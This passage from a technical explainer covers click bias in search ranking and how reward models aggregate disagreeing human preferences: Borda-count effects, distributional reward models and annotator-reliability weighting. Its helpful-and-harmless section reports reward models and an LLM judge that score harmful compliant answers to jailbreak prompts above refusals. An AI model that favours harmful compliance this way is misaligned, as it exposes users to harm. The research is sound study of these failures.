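The examination model assumes that position affects only whether users see a result. But people also click on top results because they trust the search engine, even when the summary looks unpromising, which is called trust bias. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that inverse propensity weighting can't correct this bias, except in a special case they consider too unlikely to matter in practice.

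Suppose every user sees the first result. Everyone who finds it relevant clicks on it, and so do 20% of those who don't. If R is the share of users who find a result relevant, the first result's click rate is 0.2 + 0.8R. Only 20% of users see the fifth result, and they click on it if it is relevant and never by mistake, so its click rate is 0.2R. If the pages in these two positions are each relevant to half of all users, they get 60 and 10 clicks per 100 showings. The usual weights, which divide clicks by the probability that a user saw the result, turn these into 60 and 50.

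Raising the weight of the fifth position from 5 to 6 would make these two equal. But if both pages were relevant to everyone, they would get 100 and 20 clicks, and the new weight would turn the 20 into 120. The right weight depends on the pages' relevance, which the developer is trying to find out.

Vardasbi and colleagues subtract the mistaken clicks before they divide. If the click rate at position k is α_k R + β_k, each showing counts as

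$$\frac{c-\beta_k}{\alpha_k}$$

In the example, β is 0.2 and α is 0.8 for the first position, so the 60 clicks become (60 − 20)/0.8 = 50, which is the correct number. A page shown first gets a small penalty of −0.25 if the user doesn't click it. If the same trust bias had affected A's 30 clicks, A's relevance would be 12.5%, not 30%.

The correction requires developers to estimate two numbers for each position, where simple weighting requires one. In the team's experiments it came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods, but the clicks were again simulated, with rates of mistaken clicks modelled on estimates from real users.

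Oosterhuis later showed that these methods can't be extended much further. Nearly all of them turn each click or non-click into a number and take the average. He proved that such an average can be unbiased only if the click rate has the form αR + β, where R is the page's relevance and α and β don't depend on R.

Plausible behaviour can break this condition. For example, users might look through the whole list and then pick one result with probability proportional to its relevance, as in the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. If the relevances of the other results add up to 0.01, users pick a page with relevance 0.1 in 91% of cases, and would pick a page with relevance 1 in its place in 99%. The second page is ten times as relevant but gets only slightly more clicks. Fitting a full model of user behaviour avoids this limit, but Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that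 the fitted relevances will be the true ones. He suggests replacing "unbiased" in the field's name with "debiased" or "click-based".

### Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulations in which clicks roughly follow the model that the correction assumes. Such simulations were still common in 2025. In *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025) called inverse propensity weighting the most common choice in the field and tested their extension of it on simulated clicks.

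The Chinese search engine Baidu made a tougher test possible when it released logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the original experiments on this data, none of four correction methods did better overall than ignoring position bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the experiments were flawed, because putting the rated pages in random order scored higher than every method in that comparison. They cleaned part of the data, trained their own language models on it and compared six corrections with three uncorrected methods.

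Position bias was present. Four methods estimated it from different information and gave similar results, and every correction that predicts clicks did so better than an uncorrected model. Yet the corrections hardly improved the rankings' agreement with the experts' ratings. The choice of page features and training loss made a much larger difference.

The team also trained six language models from scratch, some to judge each result separately and others to compare all the results on a page. The table gives their scores on a measure that adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. A random order scores about 6.7.

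| Training method | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Relevance and position bias learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Whole page of results | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The best click-trained ranker used no correction, and propensity weighting lowered the score in both rows. BM25, a decades-old word-matching formula, ranked the pages better than any click-trained ranker.

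Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations but can't confirm any of them. The clicks came from the top ten results, while the experts also rated pages from much further down. Only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranking may already have been so good that a model could learn little more from its clicks. The experts and the users may also have wanted different pages, in which case using clicks better would not bring a ranking closer to the experts' opinion. The study corrected only for position, and other corrections might do better. The live test on scientific articles used further clicks to judge the rankings, while the Baidu test used experts, so the two results do not contradict each other.

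### Clicks or labels from a language model

Developers can now avoid position bias in clicks by having a language model rate the pages instead. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared clicks with such ratings, training ranking models on about 260,000 queries each from Baidu and Sogou, two Chinese search engines. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated the results from 0 to 4. It labelled about 2.6 million results in under eight hours on eight graphics processors when it rated a query's whole list at once, compared with 52 hours when it rated one page at a time.

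The researchers then tested the trained rankers against human ratings. The table shows how close each ranking came to the ideal order, where 1 is a perfect score. The clicks column uses the correction that worked best on the Sogou data.

| Test queries | Trained on clicks | Trained on model labels | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou, frequent | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.953 |
| Sogou, medium | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.892 |
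| Sogou, rare | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.865 |
| Baidu, frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| Baidu, medium | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Baidu, rare | 0.571 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

Clicks were slightly better for frequent queries and model labels were better for the rest. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that most results for a common query are on topic, and clicks show which of them users find trustworthy or well made. A rare query gets few clicks, they argue, but a language model can still assess whether a page matches it. As with the Baidu data, correcting only for position gave disappointing results on the Sogou data, scoring 0.866 over all queries against 0.867 with no correction.

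The combined ranker trains on both sources at once and learns how much weight to give each, depending on how common the query is. The learned weight on the model labels hardly varied, from about 0.97 for frequent queries to 0.99 for the others, so the improvement seems to come from having both signals rather than from switching between them.

The language model's labels also contain errors. It was more lenient than the human raters and gave far fewer zeros. Among pages that people rated highly, its ordering correlated only weakly with theirs (about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test may also favour the model, because it received the same rating guidelines as the people whose ratings determined the scores. Clicks, by contrast, reflect users' own reasons for choosing a page, and no users compared the finished rankings.

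## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Like the ranking for "jaguar", a reward model trained on pooled comparisons has to serve people who want different things, and it gives each response only one score. When there are two responses, the one the larger group prefers scores higher, as it did for "jaguar", but when there are three or more, another response can score higher than the larger group's favorite.

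Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question: A, B and C. Of the people who judge the answers, 60% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone follows their own ranking when comparing two answers, and developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair. The table shows each answer's share of wins and its score after fitting the Bradley–Terry model, with C's score set to 0.

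| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A wins every head-to-head vote, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B outscores A only because C is included, even though nobody ranks C first. If developers drop C and fit the model again, A scores 0.41 higher than B.

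Training the policy magnifies the difference. If the old policy is equally likely to give any of the three answers and β is 0.1, the new policy gives B more than 95% of the time. Without C, it gives A about 98% of the time.

The average win rate is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count if every pair is compared equally often, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can give each response any score.

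### Why the scores follow the win rates

Let p(a, b) be the share of people who pick response a over response b. Adding up the reward-model loss over all pairs gives

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a\neq b} p(a,b)\,\log\sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response a, this gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\big[\sigma(r_a-r_b) - p(a,b)\big] = 0$$

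The first term is the model's predicted win rate against b, and the second is the actual win rate. The model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors for each response must cancel out. In the example, it predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 60%, is correct.

We still need to show that a higher win rate means a higher score. Let f(t) be the predicted average win rate of a response with score t against all the responses on the list. A higher t improves its chances against every opponent, so f increases with t. The derivative condition makes f(r_a) equal to a's real average win rate, counting a's match against itself as half a win. Since f is the same function for every response, a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

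The derivative condition is much older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Zermelo, and then to Bradley and Terry, who independently rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. The ordering by Borda count doesn't need this assumption, so it also applies to people who disagree. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the ordering applies to DPO too. The responses whose probability DPO raises most, relative to the old policy, are those with the highest Borda count.

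Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so training cannot change one score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This cannot happen when each response's score can be set independently, because if everyone prefers one response to another, and each person's ranking is consistent, the preferred response also wins at least as often against every third response.

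### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

Developers rarely compare every pair of responses equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the highest-scoring response is the one that wins most often against a randomly drawn opponent.

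In the example, suppose developers draw A and B equally often and C less. B still ranks first as long as C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, but below that A ranks first. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mix of responses won't settle which response should rank first.

Shirali and colleagues checked how often this matters using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda counts under different mixes of options. For 306 questions (20%), at least one mix ranked the options differently than equal sampling did, including 136 where the top option changed. The 20% is only a rough guide for chatbots, because the options were survey answers and the values came from a statistical model of choice.

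Language models add another difficulty because they often produce the same answer in many wordings. If a model phrases C in ten ways, the data will contain many comparisons that B wins easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has. Developers then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

Majority-vote labels change the rule as well. If developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes out on top. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head votes they win. A routine step in cleaning data thus replaces one voting rule with another. (There are further rules, such as maximal lotteries, and a measure of how much average utility a rule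 can lose, called distortion.)

Borda count has its defenders. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics object that this rewards blandness, and voting theorists have long known that it gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the blandness with three equally large groups who judge summaries:

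| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the medium summary has the highest Borda count, although nobody likes it much and its average utility is the lowest. It wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival, but as with A and B, a low β can turn a small lead in score into a large one in the policy.

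### Why comparisons miss how much people care

The college-admissions chatbot shows the problem with only two responses. Suppose that seeing the Pell Grant information costs 80% of users 1 unit of utility, compared with seeing other content, and gives the other 20%, the low-income students, a gain of 10. The average gain is

$$0.8\times(-1) + 0.2\times 10 = 1.2$$

so the chatbot should include it if the aim is to maximize average utility. If users always pick what suits them better, 80% of comparisons go against it, and its fitted score is 1.39 lower than that of the other content.

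The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1. The average would then be a loss of 0.6, and leaving the information out would be right. A method that uses only the comparisons has to give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that comparisons alone cannot identify average utility in general, however many there are. Ratings of utility would avoid this problem if people reported their utilities truthfully on a common scale, because fitting a score to the ratings by least squares gives the average.

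Noisy choices reveal something about the strength of preferences, but not enough to rank options reliably by average utility. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those who lose 1 reject the information 73% of the time, and those who gain 10 almost always accept it. Only 58% of comparisons now go against the information, but that is still a majority. The formula flattens out at large gaps, so a gain of 10 produces almost the same acceptance rate as a gain of 5. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot reliably reveal the ranking under such models either.

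Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward model ranks responses by average utility if the disagreement acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response (and the noise is of an ordinary kind, such as a bell curve). A response with a higher average then has a better chance of being preferred in any comparison. Raters who are equally careless about everything come close to meeting this condition. The college users do not, because they all place the same value on the other content, but most value the grant information at 2.2 below its average and the rest at 8.8 above it.

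A reward model can fail to put the option with the highest average value first, even when a majority prefers that option to each alternative. In another of the paper's examples, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer A to both B and C. But B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the reward model puts B first.

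Borda count neglects strong preferences, and whether this is a fault depends on whose preferences they are. This hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What extra information would help

Asking the same person about the same pair several times can show how strongly they prefer one option, if their choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A student who accepts the grant information every time has a larger utility gap between the two options than one who accepts it a quarter of the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed per person grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must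 get right. One of the paper's methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

Even a few repeats may be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The method also infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, and it uses the same conversion for everyone. A person who mildly but reliably prefers short answers would be treated as caring about them a lot.

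Shirali and colleagues take another approach, which requires a vote from every type of user on each pair. Suppose there are two types, and response b is worth 3 more than a to one type and 1 less to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that both pick b rather than both picking a are

$$\frac{\sigma(3)\,\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(-3)\,\sigma(1)} = e^{3-1} = e^2$$

The exponent is the sum of the two gaps, so the unanimous votes alone are enough to find the average gap, which is 1. The method has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. The team proved that with more than three types, no loss that trains the policy directly on such votes can use those pairs and still reliably find the best policy.

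The paper tested this with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium texts. Real annotators are not so clearly labelled. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous votes. For DPO the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

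In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to test the effect of hidden context. The original prompts revealed which criterion the annotators had used, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This makes the conflict in the training data partly artificial. GPT-3.5 also agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as the annotators.

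They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one chatbot had refused or answered safely and another had complied. A second test used ordinary questions and measured how often the reward models picked the answer that annotators had found more helpful.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer |
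|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness resisted the jailbreaks but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both restored most of the helpfulness, but the resulting model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. The researchers explain this by Borda count, since a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt often beats a refusal on helpfulness. Other ways of merging the two criteria would probably also have given a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the result is stronger evidence that mixing them matters than it is for any particular voting rule. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

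A simpler simulation tests the theorem more directly. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was a. Above 0.8, a hidden coin toss set its utility to either 2a or 0. Average utility therefore rises with a across the whole range, but options above 0.8 win only about half their comparisons. The learned scores dropped at 0.8, closely following the Borda count.

### Predicting a range of scores

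Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The range is meant to show how much the response's value varies with the hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data, so it should not shrink to a point as data grows.

One version gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If annotators picked a over b, the loss is

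$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression after the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn from a's curve is higher than one drawn from b's. If a's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 1, that chance is 76%. If one of them is 3, it falls to 62%. A response that wins about half the time against both excellent and terrible rivals therefore gets a wide curve, since a narrow one would predict losses to the excellent rivals and wins over the terrible ones.

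The categorical version replaces the curve with probabilities on ten evenly spaced scores u₁ to u₁₀. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i,j} p(u_i\mid a)\,p(u_j\mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where w is 1 if u_i is higher than u_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This again measures the predicted chance that a beats b, but it allows a response to have two separate peaks.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

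$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, but a single value says little, because 0.53 means two criteria in one version and one criterion in the other.

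Developers can also use the range to score responses cautiously. The team replaced each response's mean with its first percentile, the score that the model predicts only 1% of cases will fall below. Suppose a safe answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a harmful one has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the safe one.

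| Model trained on both criteria | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best result, harmful preferences fell from 47 pairs to 25, and the model was not told which criterion lay behind any label. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used the mean, so the gain came from the caution.

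Caution suits jailbreaks because the disputed answer is the one to avoid. It would not help with the Pell Grant information, which most users slightly dislike and whose lowest scores are therefore negative. Any such method is also limited in how well it can estimate disagreement. If people split 50–50 between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or two camps may have strong and opposite preferences. DPL can tell these cases apart only through its assumptions about the shape of the score distribution and through other comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved that the usual kind of training, which minimizes an average loss, can't reliably estimate from anonymous data how much the score gap between two responses varies across people.

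### Tests on newer reward models

Later work has tested distributional reward models on real disagreement between annotators, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They measured how accurately each model predicted the annotators' choices and how well it distinguished pairs the annotators strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. On the second measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

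| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Original bell-curve DPL | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Revised bell-curve version | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

The original DPL loss detected some disagreement but was barely better than chance at picking the preferred response in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues' revision also uses ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for similar responses getting similar scores. These changes restored the accuracy, but detection remained weak. Larger models alone did not fix detection, since two leading reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.49 and 0.40 on it.

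A single bell curve also can't represent raters who split into two camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that helpfulness ratings fell into separate clusters for 28% of the HelpSteer2 responses they examined. Their reward model refines random noise step by step into a score, much as image generators refine noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of scores that can have several peaks. The spread had more than one peak for 63% of responses with both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of those on which annotators nearly agreed.

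Wang and colleagues' cautious score, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, improved the choice between candidate answers by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. It helped more to let the model skip the 30% of decisions where its predictions were least certain, which raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model, which predicts a range of scores, averaged 66.2 in accuracy across the benchmarks, while the best reward model in the comparison averaged 76.9. That model is about the same size, but it gives one score per response and was trained on different data.

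Other methods apply caution at different stages. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes that policy training penalize responses with a long tail of low scores. *DARC* (2026) penalizes disputed responses when the chatbot chooses its answer, and reports the largest gains on the most disputed prompts. But when it relies on a reward model, it estimates disagreement from how much the score changes when the response is reworded, and rewording can change the score even when people agree.

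## Separating mistakes from real disagreement

A distributional reward model can flag a response that divides people, but it can't show whether they want different things or some of them misread it. An older family of methods assumes that every question has one true answer, estimates how often each rater finds it, and gives more accurate raters more weight.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. It has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer. If there are two possible answers and the rater is equally likely to get either one wrong, the table reduces to one number, the rater's accuracy.

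Nobody knows the true answers or the accuracies at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate the rater's accuracy.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to the accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

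Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization, or EM. In step 3, a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of their chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The first rater multiplies the odds for A by 9, and the other two together multiply the odds for B by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be the true answer, although it lost the vote. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the stronger one. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out, taking logarithms turns the calculation into a weighted vote.

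It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between raters is enough if they make their mistakes independently. In this example, the strong rater agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Write c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a perfect rater. Two raters then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, so the three agreement rates give

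$$c_{\text{strong}}^2 = \frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

This makes c 0.8 and the strong rater's accuracy 90%. But c could also be −0.8, which would make the strong rater right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well, so choosing between them requires assuming that most raters do better than chance.

It also needs a lot of data. The number of labels has to grow at least in proportion to the number of raters times the square of the number of possible answers, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

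### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose that in the town where 73% of people want short answers and 27% want long ones, everyone mistakenly picks the answer they like less 5% of the time. Length decides 30% of the comparisons, and the rest depend on something everyone agrees about, such as a factual error. With plenty of raters per pair, the model labels the short answer as correct whenever length decides the comparison. Measured against the model's labels, people who want short answers have an accuracy of 95%, and those who want long ones have an accuracy of 68%.

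The odds that a vote is correct are 19 to 1 for the majority group, which likes short answers, and about 2.1 to 1 for the minority, which likes long ones. One majority vote therefore outweighs three minority votes, even on factual errors, which both groups spot equally well. If length decided every comparison, the minority's accuracy would be 5%, and the model would count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

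Versions for comparisons share this assumption but replace the true answer with a true score for each item. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), which had web search among its applications, added rater quality to the Bradley–Terry model. In this version, the chance that rater k prefers A is

$$q_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

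where q_k is the chance that the rater reports the preference the scores imply instead of its reverse. Another version multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater:

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

A rater with q = 0.9 picks the worse item about 10% of the time even when the gap between the items is enormous, so q is suited to modeling careless clicking. A rater with α = 0.5 often gets close comparisons wrong but rarely gets obvious ones wrong. However, α could also be low because the rater doesn't much care about the qualities that matter to the other raters.

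*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this second kind with EM and reports that it withstands spammers and raters who deliberately answer wrongly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) also estimates rewards and rater rationality together, and adds confidence intervals for the rewards.

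### What annotators disagreed about

Whether reliability weighting suits language-model data depends on how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took their disputed pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref annotators compared two responses and either called a tie or said which was better, and whether slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant.

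Agreement was low in both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues restored them.

They developed their list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, using 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of them then sorted 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

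| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
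| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or degenerate output | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot described itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both responses reflect reasonable readings of the request, and a more reliable rater couldn't tell which one the user meant.

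Not all the votes in the last row are careless, since some errors are hard to spot and people may differ over how much an error matters. On the other hand, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators. Two responses that differ in length give people a reason to disagree, but the people who voted may not have had any settled view about length.

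A standard reward model is unlikely to distinguish a unanimous choice from a narrow majority. Majority labels don't record the difference. Even when the data includes individual votes, each pair has only a few, so the model must learn to predict from the text alone which other pairs people will disagree on.

One HelpSteer2 reward model, trained to predict the 1-to-5 scores from aggregated labels, scored one response 1.57 points higher than the other when annotators agreed. The gap was still 1.34 points when each response had an annotator who found it significantly better.

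Language models used as judges behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues had one compare the MultiPref responses, and it picked a winner in 76% of the pairs on which annotators sharply disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, it favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot that consistently refuses such requests would therefore lose points for doing so.

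In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the gaps reflect how divided people are. They had a language model vote ten times on each training pair and converted the votes into a margin between 0 and 1. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. They then trained for a wider gap where the margin was larger.

To test this, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with only one. The method doesn't require information about why people disagree, but it relies on ten samples from one language model to represent many people.

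### Responses with no stable opinion behind them

Both reliability models and the list of causes assume that a vote expresses something the rater would still think tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on this:

- **Time.** Does the rater give the same answer to the same question later?
- **Framing.** Does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- **Order.** Does it survive swapping the two responses?
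- **Related items.** Do the rater's answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

They link failing the time check mainly to having no opinion, and failing the framing check to opinions made up on the spot. Failing the order check suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.

The framing check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The percentage is rough because it comes from only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

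Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how inconsistency affects majority labels. The PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a harm theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

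They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators, split at the median, flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did.

The flips show that the label depends heavily on who votes, but the half that didn't flip could still be wrong. The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it can penalize careful judgement. Someone who rates a mild self-harm prompt 10 and a severe one 90 will get a higher ratio than someone who rates all self-harm prompts about the same.

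Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people either.

### Weighting pairs by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) brought the Dawid–Skene model into language-model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and has four steps.

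It first runs EM on the votes, which for each pair can be for A, for B, or for a tie. This gives each annotator a three-by-three confusion matrix, and the average of its diagonal entries is the annotator's reliability score.

Next, the method labels each pair with its most probable true answer and discards the pairs where that answer is a tie.

For the remaining pairs, it measures how far the reliable annotators agree. Suppose three annotators with reliability 0.7 pick A and one with reliability 0.6 picks B. A's share P of the reliability is then 2.1/2.7, or 78%. The consistency score is

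$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0 for an even split and about 0.24 here.

Finally, the method trains the policy with DPO but multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

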